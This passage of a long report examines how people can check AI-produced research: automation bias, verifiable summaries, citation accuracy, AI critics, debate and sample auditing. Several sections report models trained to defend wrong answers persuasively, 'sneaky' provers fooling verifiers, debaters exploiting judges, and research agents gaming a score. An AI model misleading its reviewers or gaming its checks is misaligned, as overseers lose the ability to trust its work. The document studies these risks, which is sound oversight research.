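Neither survey shows whether the checks work. Two hours may be plenty for output with a clear answer, such as a program with good tests, and far too little for a new proof. Experiments in which researchers plant errors come closer to showing whether the checks work.

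### When the machine is wrong

Psychologists have studied automation bias for decades, mostly in aviation and medicine. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a standard category of cancer risk. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

When the suggestion is correct, a radiologist who assigns the right category has approved it, so the accuracy rate in those cases is *s*. When the suggestion is wrong, a radiologist who assigns the wrong category may have accepted it or made a different mistake, so the error rate in those cases is an upper limit on *f*.

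| Radiologists | Right answer when the AI was right (*s*) | Right answer when the AI was wrong | Highest possible *f* | Lowest possible *s/f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 80.2% | 1.0 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 75.2% | 1.1 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 54.5% | 1.5 |

If most of the wrong answers came from accepting the AI's suggestion, the inexperienced radiologists' agreement with the AI was almost no evidence that it was right. Experience helped a lot, but even the experts were right less than half the time when the AI was wrong. The study had no readings done without the AI for comparison, so some of the errors might have happened because the cases were hard.

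Training in the use of AI doesn't seem to remove the problem. In a 2025 trial, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose with suggestions from ChatGPT. All the doctors had taken a course on using AI. Half saw correct suggestions, and the other half saw deliberate errors in three of the cases. The doctors who saw the errors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. They had 75 minutes for the six cases, so they were not rushed in the way that an overloaded referee is.

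The trial compared doctors given bad advice with doctors given good advice. It had no group without advice, so we can't tell how much worse the misled doctors did than unaided ones. Still, the planted errors affected trained professionals who had time to think.

Errors also become harder to catch as they become rarer. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered images for a tool, a task much like screening luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who almost never find anything tend to stop looking sooner and to require more evidence before reporting that they found something.

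If referees behave in the same way, better AI systems will make human review less effective. If 500 of 1,000 results were flawed and reviewers missed 7% of the flawed ones, 35 would go undetected, compared with three if only ten were flawed and reviewers missed 30%. Users are safer with the better system because it makes fewer errors, even though reviewers catch a smaller share of them. But searching pictures isn't much like reading an argument, and reviewers of research may keep looking longer because they expect papers to have problems.

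### Errors that training makes more convincing

These experiments used errors that researchers had inserted, but training can also make a system's own errors harder to spot. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained language models with human approval as the reward, a standard method at the time. The models answered questions about long passages and attempted programming problems, and people had three to ten minutes to judge each answer.

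After training, people approved more of the answers even though the models had not improved at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the passages and 18 on the programs. In the approval test's terms, the training raised *f*. The models had learned, for instance, to defend wrong answers more persuasively and to write programs that were harder to read.

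The study used older, weaker models and reviewers with little time, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current systems. But reviewers would also have little time if AI produced research faster than people could check it. OpenAI had a related problem on a much larger scale in April 2025, when it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. It explained that it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback.

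Companies have since relied more on rewards that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests. This reduces the incentive to persuade a reviewer but creates an incentive to exploit the test, as some of Anthropic's research agents did when they retrained the same model to get a higher score by chance. Where research has no such test, systems will probably still be trained on people's opinions, and rewarding a system for the approval of hurried reviewers gives it an incentive to learn what they overlook.

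### Whether reliance on AI weakens the skill of checking

Reviewers who depend on AI may also become worse at catching its mistakes. He and colleagues cite research in which it is still mainly experienced programmers who can evaluate and debug AI-written code, and access to AI widens the gap between them and less experienced programmers. This fits the "missing junior loop" that Catalini and colleagues describe.

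A randomised trial supports this concern. In January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin reported Anthropic research in which 52 programmers worked on tasks with a code library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, and those who had used the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the rest. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, the part of the quiz closest to reviewing. Programmers with the assistant were not significantly faster at the tasks. The quiz came shortly after a single session, so the trial can't show how the programmers' skills would have developed over a year.

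Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found a similar pattern in a trial with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with a version of GPT-4 scored 48% higher on the practice problems than students without it, but 17% lower on a later exam without AI.

Evidence that experienced professionals lose skills they already have is thinner. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish clinics, before and after the clinics introduced an AI system that points out possible growths. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of these procedures before the change and in 22.4% after it. This wasn't a randomised trial, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed over the same months. But it measured the ability reviewers need to notice something wrong when no machine points it out.

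How people use AI may matter as much as how often. In Bastani's trial, another group of students used a tutor that gave hints instead of answers, and they did about as well on the exam as students who had practised without AI. In the trial by Shen and Tamkin, programmers who asked the assistant to explain its code scored much higher than those who only let it write the code. They spent some of the time AI saved them on understanding the code, and an overloaded reviewer is likely to give up that kind of effort first.

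## Can a reader check a summary?

Overloaded reviewers could judge more results if each came with a short summary of what it claims and why. But if an AI system condenses a 60-page paper into one page, reviewers must either trust the system or read all 60 pages to check the summary, which saves them no time. A verifiable summary is meant to avoid this choice by tying each claim to evidence that readers can check.

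### What makes a summary checkable

The evidence a reader needs depends on the claim. To check a claim about what a paper found, the reader needs the passage that reports the finding. To check a number, the reader needs the data and code that produced it, to rerun the calculation. For a theorem, the evidence can be a formal proof, as in the reading guides that link the Riemann proof to its Lean code.

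In *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, Spitale and Germani (2026) want AI tools to report three measures with every summary. Coverage is the share of claims that link to a source. Depth is the effort it takes to get from a claim to the passage that supports it. Warrant is whether the source supports the claim. Suppose a summary makes 20 claims, 18 of them have links, and 12 of the linked sources support the claim. Coverage is 90%, but only 60% of the claims are supported. If each link opens the exact passage, a reader might check all 18 in 18 minutes. If each link opens a long report and finding the passage takes 20 minutes, the same checks take six hours.

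Readers should also be able to check one claim without trusting the rest. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, points out that ordinary papers make this hard. The author knows which evidence supports which claim, but writes it up as prose, and every reviewer has to reconstruct the connections. Ma proposes that authors publish a "blueprint" alongside the paper, which lists claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions separately and records which support or contradict each other. A statistician could then check one step in an argument without following the biology around it. The idea comes from the plans that Lean users make to divide a long proof among many people. Ma has built a prototype, but accepts that dividing up an argument well takes expert judgement, so some of the work moves from the reader to the author.

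Links can also give readers false confidence. Celik and Al-Hashimi warn that claims may support one another in a circle, so that each has a link but none has outside evidence.

A summary should also let readers detect what it leaves out, which is much harder to arrange.

### One abstract, claim by claim

A paper about AI summaries makes a good test case because its tables contain most of the evidence for its abstract. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested whether AI systems broaden scientists' conclusions when summarising them. They looked for summaries that turned a finding about particular patients into a statement about a whole category of people, moved a finding from the past tense to the present, or turned a description into a recommendation.

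| Claim in the abstract | Evidence in the paper | What a reader can find out in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| The study compared 4,900 AI summaries with the originals | Counts of 4,300 summaries of abstracts and 600 of full articles | The counts add up |
| Most models broadened the conclusions, even when told to be accurate | Results for each model and prompt | Six of the ten models differed significantly from the originals, but the tables give results for the accuracy prompt for only six models |
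| Three models overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases | Summaries with a broad conclusion, minus originals with one | Subtraction gives both ends of the range: 46 − 20 = 26 and 93 − 20 = 73, out of 100 medical abstracts |
| AI summaries were nearly five times more likely than experts' to contain broad conclusions | A regression coefficient of 1.579 | $e^{1.579} \approx 4.85$, which matches the abstract, but it is a ratio of odds |
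| Newer models tended to do worse | Results for each model | This holds for ChatGPT-4o, LLaMA 3.3 and DeepSeek, but not clearly for ChatGPT-4.5 or Claude |
| The bias risks large-scale misinterpretation of research | The researchers' reasoning | The study didn't test any readers |

The numbers are right, but two of the checks revealed problems with the abstract's wording. "Nearly five times more likely" refers to an odds ratio of 4.85, but it sounds like a comparison of percentages. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 30% of the experts' summaries had broad conclusions, that ratio would mean about 68% of the AI summaries did, a little over twice the share. The abstract also slightly overgeneralises by referring to AI summaries in general, when the comparison with experts covered only GPT models and DeepSeek.

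These checks show that the abstract matches the tables, but the tables are only right if people correctly sorted thousands of summaries into "broad" and "restricted". Peters and Chin-Yee have posted their data, but rechecking it all would take far more than ten minutes. A reader can at least look at an example. One trial found that two specific weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide beat a placebo at improving blood sugar control over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 summarised this by calling the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients.

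The abstract also lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models tested but omits its result. Summaries by Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals, which matters to anyone choosing a tool. A careful reader could notice the omission, because the abstract mentions ten models and gives figures for three.

### How accurate AI summaries are

Peters and Chin-Yee also found that telling a model not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Setting the models' "temperature", which controls how random their output is, to zero instead of 0.7 cut those odds by 76%. The researchers treated the original text as the standard and didn't ask whether the broader conclusions were justified, so some of them may be true.

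Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on news, science, legal texts and other material. People who didn't know who or what had written each summary ranked the human-written one higher in 66–90% of comparisons, depending on the model. On five-point scales, human summaries led by 0.17 to 0.51 points on informativeness and faithfulness to the source. But GPT and Claude led by 0.13 to 0.25 on coherence, the one of these qualities that a reader can judge without opening the source.

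Other studies are more favourable to AI. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* (Stenzl, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) used a panel of AI models to check statements about cancer research against the original titles and abstracts. The panel found support for 88.9% of the statements in AI-written scientific summaries and 61.6% of those in human-written summaries for the public. However, the two sets of summaries covered different papers, and the human writers had probably added background for lay readers, which counted as unsupported even when it was true. Several of the researchers work for Pfizer or Digital Science. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues checked claims against outside sources as well, and people did slightly better. A smaller exploratory comparison, *Using Large Language Models to Summarize Evidence in Biomedical Articles*, found about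 as many errors in AI summaries as in those by human annotators.

Stenzl and colleagues' stricter standard still makes sense for a reader who wants to check a summary, because confirming a true background statement that has no source takes as much work as refuting a false one.

### How accurate the citations are

AI research tools now add links that readers can use to check their reports, but the linked pages often don't support the claims. In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues from the accounting firm PwC gave 14 models research questions that required many sources and examined the resulting reports. Nearly all the links from leading commercial models worked, and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the claim in only 39–77% of cases, depending on the model.

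A hurried reader who only checks that a link opens to a page on the right topic will therefore miss many unsupported claims. For GPT-5.4, 93.7% of citations would pass that check, but only 47.7% supported their claims. Even if every supported claim passed, about half of the claims the reader accepted would be unsupported.

Reports based on more searching had worse citations. When Onweller and colleagues raised a model's limit on searches and other tool uses from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported their claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The share of working and relevant links hardly changed, so readers would see more references and no obvious sign that a smaller share supported the claims.

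These figures may be too harsh. An AI judge decided whether each source supported its claim and counted uncertain cases as failures. A citation at the end of a passage also had to support every uncited sentence before it, though it may have been meant for only some of them. Other tests have found higher rates. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark where accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search, and another where the best system scored 65% on citation quality. Because results vary this much, readers can't assume a particular rate for a tool they haven't tested on their own kind of question.

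Checking whether a cited paper even exists can take several people. The 2026 ICLR conference rejected submissions that contained invented references, and *Science at LLM Speed* (2026) reports that at least three people reviewed every confirmed case because the screening software had also flagged real papers. A real source may not support the claim it is cited for, but it gives the reader something outside the summary to check the claim against.

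### Training answers that a weaker judge can check

A link to the evidence doesn't help readers who can't follow the evidence. Researchers have tried to train AI systems to produce answers that a less capable judge can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), OpenAI researchers trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether solutions to school-level maths problems were correct. They rewarded a larger model, the prover, for correct solutions that the verifier accepted. In other rounds they told the prover to be "sneaky" and rewarded it for wrong solutions that fooled the verifier. The verifier then learned from these attempts.

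As training went on, people with little time to check became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions but less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's. The same training therefore made explanations clearer and false ones more convincing. It also made the helpful prover somewhat less accurate, a loss that later researchers called the "legibility tax".

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) uses two models to try to avoid that loss of accuracy. One solves the problem, and the other, the translator, rewrites the solution in a form that is easier to check. The solver stays as accurate as before because its training doesn't change. But the researchers judged the gain in clarity only qualitatively and left tests with people for later. Someone also has to check that the translation matches the solution. A mismatch of this kind occurred between OpenAI's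 Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean proof, which turned out to contain different arguments.

### Critics

Another approach is to have a second AI system point out flaws. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries, and the criticisms helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some that writers had planted to mislead them. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a similar critic for computer code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

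Readers can confirm a flaw that a critic points out more easily than they can rule out other flaws, as with the bug reports that Leike describes. Ma cites recent benchmarks in which automated systems missed far too many significant errors in scientific manuscripts to serve as a filter, so when a critic finds no flaws, that is weak evidence that a paper is sound.

### Debate between models

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers while a person decides which one is right. Each system can win by exposing the other's mistakes, and the researchers hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than the truth.

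Early experiments with debate gave mixed results. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates didn't help people answer questions about long passages. In 2023 and 2024, Julian Michael, Akbir Khan and their colleagues found that debate did help when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. In Khan's experiments, people were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one. Zachary Kenton and colleagues then tested AI judges when the debaters had no hidden text, and debate no longer reliably beat having the judge answer alone.

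*Confirmation bias* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which judges heard from a single advocate, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges agreed more often with stronger advocates, which made the judges less accurate. Researchers call this setup consultancy, and of these experimental setups it is the closest to a reader with one AI-written summary.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared debate with a single advocate in five experiments with 507 people. The topics were scientific developments that few people know about, such as "mirror life", and about half the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Participants chose between two statements, read short arguments by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but showed no real change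 with a single advocate (51.3% to 48.8%).

The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but the percentages fit a group of 92 people, and in a group that size 57.6% is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected from guessing. A reviewer who approved 57.6% of sound results and 42.4% of flawed ones would have an *s/f* of 1.36, compared with 4.75 for the careful reviewer in the earlier example. Carro and colleagues raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3% by combining several people's answers in a weighted vote. Debate was less dependable for AI judges. It helped GPT-5.2, but Claude Sonnet 4 seemed to do worse after it.

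People may have done better on a more familiar subject. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges assessed 70.1% of COVID-19 claims correctly after a debate. AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right on 78.5%.

People's confidence after a debate may be a sign of whether they are right. Carro and colleagues found that people who were very confident afterwards were more often right, and that those who had started out less confident gained more from the debate.

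But a debater can also win through style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon, padding or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved judgements 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. The researchers had kept only debates in which the trick swayed at least one AI model, so the average trick might work less well than this result suggests. But a model that learned from winning debates would also keep the tricks that worked.

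Researchers have begun to train models through debate, and Carro and colleagues' review of this work includes mixed results. In one 2026 experiment, this training made models less likely to exploit flaws in their reward, but in another, the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

### What a list of supported claims leaves out

Suppose an AI system tests a useless training method in 40 experiments, using a statistical threshold that a useless method passes 5% of the time. On average, two experiments will seem to succeed. The system's summary describes only those two, links each number to the right data and provides code that reproduces it. The summary's conclusion is wrong, even though coverage and warrant are both 100% and a reader can check everything in it in ten minutes.

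The reader could catch this only by knowing about the other 38 experiments. A log that records every experiment as it starts, and that the summariser can't edit, would let the reader check the summary against the number of experiments run. Anthropic's automated researchers followed a similar rule, which required them to write a paper on each method before seeing its result. But a log helps only when the work divides into countable items, and nobody can list all the objections an argument about AI strategy should have considered.

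Omissions seem to be common in practice. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* collected 147 sets of comments from ten doctors who used AI summaries of patients' records. The doctors mostly liked the summaries, but they reported missing information more often than invented information. Doctors can notice a gap when they know the patient or can open the record, but a reader who has only the summary usually can't.

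Spitale and Germani describe the value of a summary of length *L* as

$$V(L) = \frac{R(L)\,U(L)}{C(L)}$$

where *R* is how much of the source the reader can recover, *C* is the attention it costs to read, and *U* is whether the reader can safely act on it. Cutting ten pages to one may lower *R* by half and *C* by nine-tenths, which makes the summary five times as valuable as long as *U* stays near 1. But if the cut removes the statement that a drug was tested only in adults, *U* collapses for a doctor who treats children. A researcher deciding whether to open the paper loses nothing. The formula is a way of thinking about the problem, without measurements behind it, but it explains why no summary can be short enough for everybody and still complete.

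It also explains how a good summary can do harm later. Someone may save a one-line summary made for sorting papers, and a colleague may paste it into a treatment guideline. If other models summarise it again, they could remove more detail. Spitale and Germani acknowledge that nobody has traced an AI summary through this kind of reuse. But long before language models, a 2009 study of the citations around one medical claim found distortions in eight of nine funded grant applications.

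A list of supported claims also can't show whether the claims matter. A summary could contain 20 true, well-sourced statements about a paper that isn't worth reading. Ma separates a result's validity from its novelty and significance, and offers blueprints only to help with validity.

### Who chooses what the reader sees

A sceptic can therefore argue that a reader who checks every claim in a summary is still rubber-stamping the summariser's choice of claims. If the summary leaves out a fatal flaw, the reader will approve the flawed result as readily as a sound one. The careful reviewer approves 95% of sound results and 20% of flawed ones. If summaries omit the flaw in half of the flawed results, the reviewer will approve 95% of that half and 20% of the rest, or 57.5% of flawed results overall. The ratio *s/f* then falls from 4.75 to 1.65, although the reviewer is just as careful as before.

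A reader could ask for a rival summary from a system rewarded for exposing what the first one left out. In the example of the 40 experiments, a rival with access to the files could point out the 38 missing ones in a sentence, and the reader could confirm this in the log. Carro and colleagues' results give this approach some support, since people improved when they heard two sides but not when they heard one. But their debaters argued over which of two given statements to choose, and nobody had to discover an omission. A rival built on the same model may also overlook the same things. And a rival rewarded for exposing omissions could list 30 trivial ones along with the serious one, leaving the reader to work out which matters.

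Readers can also ask questions that are useful for almost any result, such as what was tried and failed, which cases were exceptions, and what evidence would have changed the conclusion. Asking about exceptions after reading Peters and Chin-Yee's abstract would have brought out the result for Claude. But a question helps only if the answer comes with evidence too, and readers who don't know the field well won't think of the specific question that exposes a hidden flaw. In Carro and colleagues' study, a judge also questioned the single advocate over a few short rounds, and accuracy still didn't improve.

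Spitale and Germani fairly object to this caution because most people who read a summary would otherwise have read nothing. For a scientist deciding which of 200 papers to open, even a slightly exaggerated summary is better than none. A reviewer whose signature puts a result into use can also wait to sign until someone has examined what the summary omits.

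## Can checking a sample stand in for checking everything?

Finding out what a summary omits usually means reading the full result, and the ten reviewers in the earlier example can do that for only 30 of the 300 results that arrive each week. Under selective auditing, they would study those 30 closely, and the institution would use their findings to decide what to do with the other 270. The reviewers could draw the 30 at random, pick the ones that seem riskiest, or combine the two methods. Their choice determines what they can justifiably conclude about the results nobody read.

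### What a random sample can establish

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 results, 20 of them flawed, and a reviewer who never misses a flaw reads 149 at random. Each flawed result has about an 85% chance of being left out of the sample. The chance that all 20 are left out is about 0.85 to the 20th power, or 4%, so the reviewer finds at least one flaw a little over 95% of the time. Now suppose that only one result is flawed, but a hospital is about to rely on it. A reviewer who reads 149 results has a 15% chance of finding it, and would have to read 950 for a 95% chance.

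| Results read, out of 1,000 | Chance of finding at least one of 20 flaws | Chance of finding a single flaw | Flawed results that may remain if the reviewer finds none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | about a third | 2% | about 140 |
| 149 | 96% | 15% | about 18 |
| 500 | nearly 100% | 50% | about 4 |

The last column gives the largest number of flawed results that would still leave the reviewer a 5% chance of finding none. A reviewer who reads 149 results and finds no flaws can say that probably no more than about 2% of the batch is flawed, but can't say which results, if any, are flawed.

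The same 149 readings would support the same claim about a batch of 100,000, so random auditing is attractive when output is growing fast. But a 2% flaw rate in a batch that size would mean 2,000 flawed results.

These figures assume a reviewer who catches every flaw. A careful reviewer who catches 80% of flaws would find at least one of the 20 about 92% of the time, while the hurried reviewer from the earlier test, who catches 5%, would find one only 14% of the time. An audit can therefore get worse when reviewers spread the same hours over more results.

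Checking a random sample can show that a dataset contains errors but leave most of them in place. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes how a team translated 50 statements from this leading journal into Lean by hand and reviewed the translations. AI systems then audited all 50, and the team confirmed mistakes in 11. If the team had instead checked ten at random, it would have had about a 94% chance of finding at least one bad translation, enough to know that the set needed more work. On average, though, nearly nine of the 11 bad translations would have stayed in the dataset.

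### Choosing by risk

An auditor who cares most about a few disastrous errors should look first where they would do the most damage. Suppose one result has a 1% chance of being wrong and would waste 10,000 hours of other people's work if it were. Another has a 20% chance of being wrong but would waste 100 hours. The expected losses are 100 hours and 20 hours, so the auditor should read the more reliable result first. Heidari and Mohseni use similar reasoning when they want people to start by explaining the findings that would do the most damage if they failed, or that many others depend on.

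This kind of selection is especially valuable when results depend on one another. Suppose 19 later results rely on one false lemma, so that 20 of the 1,000 results are wrong. Reviewers who take the lemma as given, as referees usually do with earlier work, will see nothing wrong in the other 19. They can find the mistake only by reading the lemma, so checking 149 results at random has a 15% chance of catching it. The chance would be 96% if each of the 20 errors could be found separately. A reviewer who starts with the results that others use most would probably read the lemma early.

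Lean makes those connections easy to trace. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) mentions a project on Brownian motion, the random movement of particles, whose main theorem rests on 227 items. A tool called Lean Compass selected 14 of them for checks on whether they mean what they should. Other records are less reliable. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) includes a table of results from OpenAI's October release that lists whether each depends on other OpenAI papers. The table labels 19 of its 38 rows as having a formal proof of the headline result, but in two of those rows that were inspected more closely, the proof covered only part of the result. An auditor who skipped every row with that label would have missed both gaps.

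Somebody also has to judge how bad a failure would be, which depends on how people will use the result. Hospital staff know which findings will change what they prescribe, and mathematicians know which lemmas their field is about to build on. Heidari and Mohseni would keep judgements about what findings mean with people who are accountable for them. But nobody can rank 1,000 unread results without help, most obviously from another AI system.

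Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) built such a helper, OSVerify, in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*. One part searches a proof for possible errors, and another judges whether each would invalidate the proof. People then read the proofs that pass. The formula from the test for rubber-stamping gives the share of these proofs that are sound. Dividing 1 by that share gives the number of proofs people read for each sound one.

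If 5% of results are sound, people without a filter read 20 for each sound one. On research problems from the First Proof project, repeated votes by a relatively weak AI model passed 64% of the flawed proofs and 95% of the sound ones, which would cut that number to about 14. OSVerify, using the same model, passed 42% of the flawed proofs, which would cut it to about nine. These rates are somewhat optimistic because the team set the filter's threshold on the same proofs it used to measure performance.

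The filter saves experts time, but they still need to read the results it passes. In this example, if an institution accepted everything that passed, only about one in nine accepted results would be sound.

Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify, with stronger models, on 11 OpenAI preprints. In each one it found mathematical mistakes that OpenAI's own models had missed. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions survived revision. In a separate case, twelve rounds of AI review found nothing wrong with an early draft of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), OSVerify then found an error that affected three places. If each review had an independent 50% chance of catching the error, all twelve would miss it about one time in 4,000. More likely, the reviewers shared a blind spot,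 or the error was hard for any of them to catch.

An auditor who relied on those reviewers to rank risk would have placed this draft among the last to check. Choosing by risk can therefore be worse than choosing at random for errors the ranking system can't recognise, because a random draw gives each flawed result the same chance of being checked as any other.

### Mixing the two

Auditors can split their time between the riskiest results and a random sample of the rest. If they read the 100 riskiest of 1,000 results and a random 49 of the other 900, and find no flaws, they can vouch for the 100 and conclude that probably no more than about 6% of the rest are flawed.

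*AI has its own style in mathematical proving* reports a similar check on an AI system's classification of its proofs from Euclid. Two of the researchers read all 29 items the system had flagged as errors and overturned three of the flags. They also read a random 18 of the 371 proofs it had classed as taking a different route from the human proof. Even if all 18 classifications were right, around 55 of the 371 could still have been wrong. The two experts saw the system's explanation beside each proof, so automation bias may also have affected what they noticed.

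Random checks can also improve the ranking. *Bolzano* (2026) describes an AI system that attempted 420 open problems from papers at a theoretical computer science conference and flagged 41 of its answers as promising. The team reports four solutions that it checked carefully and the source papers' authors verified. Reading a random sample of the 379 unflagged answers would help show how many solutions the system had failed to flag. The US tax authority, for example, scores tax returns to choose which to audit, but it also audits others at random and uses the results of those random audits to update the scoring.

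Financial auditors often combine the two methods in a single draw. In monetary-unit sampling, every dollar is equally likely to be selected, so a $1 million invoice is a thousand times as likely to come up as a $1,000 one, and the auditor reads every invoice above a certain size. A research auditor could similarly weight each result by the harm it would do if it were wrong, and so be much more likely to read a result that affects patients than one that nobody uses, though any result could still come up. Even with this method, financial auditors promise only "reasonable assurance" that the accounts contain no misstatement large enough to matter.

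### What audits of published science have found

Scientists have audited samples of their own literature for over a decade. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration reported its attempts to repeat 100 studies from three psychology journals. Of the original studies, 97% had statistically significant results, compared with 36% of the repeats. The teams chose studies from a limited pool, so the sample wasn't strictly random, and a failed repeat can mean that the second experiment went wrong. Still, readers had good reason to trust the other papers in those journals less, even without reading them, though they couldn't tell which ones to distrust.

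In 2018 Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, using samples about five times as large on average, and 13 replicated. Before the results were known, other researchers bet on which experiments would succeed, and their predictions matched the outcomes well. That is encouraging for auditing by risk, since people in a field seem to have a fair sense of which findings are unreliable. But these were short, familiar experiments that the researchers could understand, unlike proofs with unfamiliar strategies.

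Some results are too hard to audit. A cancer biology project that Timothy Errington and colleagues reported in 2021 set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 papers but completed only 50, from 23 papers. The original papers often left out details that the teams needed, and some authors didn't help when asked. If careless researchers also keep poor records, an audit limited to experiments that can be repeated will overestimate how reliable the literature is. Auditors should therefore count a result they can't check as a failure, or at least report it separately.

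Checking whether the same data and code give the same numbers takes less work than repeating a study. In 2018 Victoria Stodden and colleagues tried this for 204 papers in *Science*, which required authors to share their materials on request, and estimated that they could reproduce the findings of 26%. In 2024 Abel Brodeur and colleagues reported that more than 85% of results from 110 papers in leading economics and political science journals were fully reproducible, though about a quarter of the papers had coding errors. Those journals had stricter rules on sharing data and code, which probably helped, but the fields and years also differ.

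AI systems could now do this rerunning for every paper, not just a sample. Heidari and Mohseni would allow that as long as a person known to the editor by name evaluates the central argument. Experts could then audit only for problems that a rerun can't detect, such as an unfair comparison or a conclusion that goes beyond the data.

### First Proof

First Proof audits systems that write proofs. It uses problems that the contributing mathematicians have already solved, so its organisers know the right answers. In February, *First Proof* (2026) described the first ten questions as too few for a benchmark and set no formal grading scheme.

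For the second batch, in June, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026, *First Proof Second Batch*) ran four AI systems themselves and collected 39 submissions. Thirty experts graded them without knowing which system had written which, with two or three referees for each submission. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, meaning the referee was confident that an expert could make the correction without anyone having to check it. This is a looser standard than a proof assistant's kernel applies.

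Together, the systems produced passing solutions to seven problems, but none made real progress on the one in metric geometry. One system found a new approach to a problem about random processes that impressed the referees. Others glossed over the hardest steps, as Tao has also found, or cited papers that didn't contain the claimed results. Some adapted a published proof by Richard Schwartz, one of the contributors, almost line by line without citing it. A referee has to know the literature to notice that, but checking a sample can reveal such a habit even if nobody reads every proof.

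The refereeing took a lot of expert time, even though the submissions were short proofs of problems that people had already solved in at most eight pages. The experts met for two days, so if each worked eight hours a day, together they spent about 12 hours on each submission.

In October, First Proof (2026) tested five systems on its third batch of problems, which had solutions of up to 12 pages. ProofCouncil, which an academic team built largely on OpenAI's models, solved nine for $1,888. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven for $36. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that MerLean solved four, Anthropic's Siege solved three, and Humanize, which used an open-weight model, solved none.

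Ten problems give only a rough estimate of how often a system succeeds. Nine successes out of ten are compatible with a long-run success rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%, and seven out of ten with a rate from about 35% to 93%. The organisers also chose the problems for variety and difficulty, and for the second batch they tested candidates on other AI models and dropped two that proved too easy. So the scores describe performance on short, hard problems with known answers. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) instead tests models on a random sample of conjectures that mathematicians have made.

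First Proof avoids the reporting bias in companies' announcements by publishing every submission, so outsiders can see how often a system is wrong when it claims to have a proof. But a high score doesn't show that any other proof by the same system is correct. If 90% of ProofCouncil's proofs are right, a mathematician who receives a new one still has to check whether it is.

### Whether the threat of an audit makes people careful

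Audits can improve results that nobody reads, because authors don't know in advance which ones the auditor will choose. Suppose an author saves 20 hours by not checking a result. The auditor reads one result in 50 and catches 80% of the flaws, so a careless author whose result is flawed has a 1.6% chance of being caught. If the author weighs only costs and benefits, the penalty has to be worth at least 20/0.016, or 1,250 hours, about 31 working weeks. If the auditor catches only 5% of flaws, it has to be worth 20,000 hours, roughly ten years. In general, with a saving *g*, an audit rate *q*, a detection rate *d* and a penalty *L*, carelessness doesn't pay when

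$$q\,d\,L > g$$

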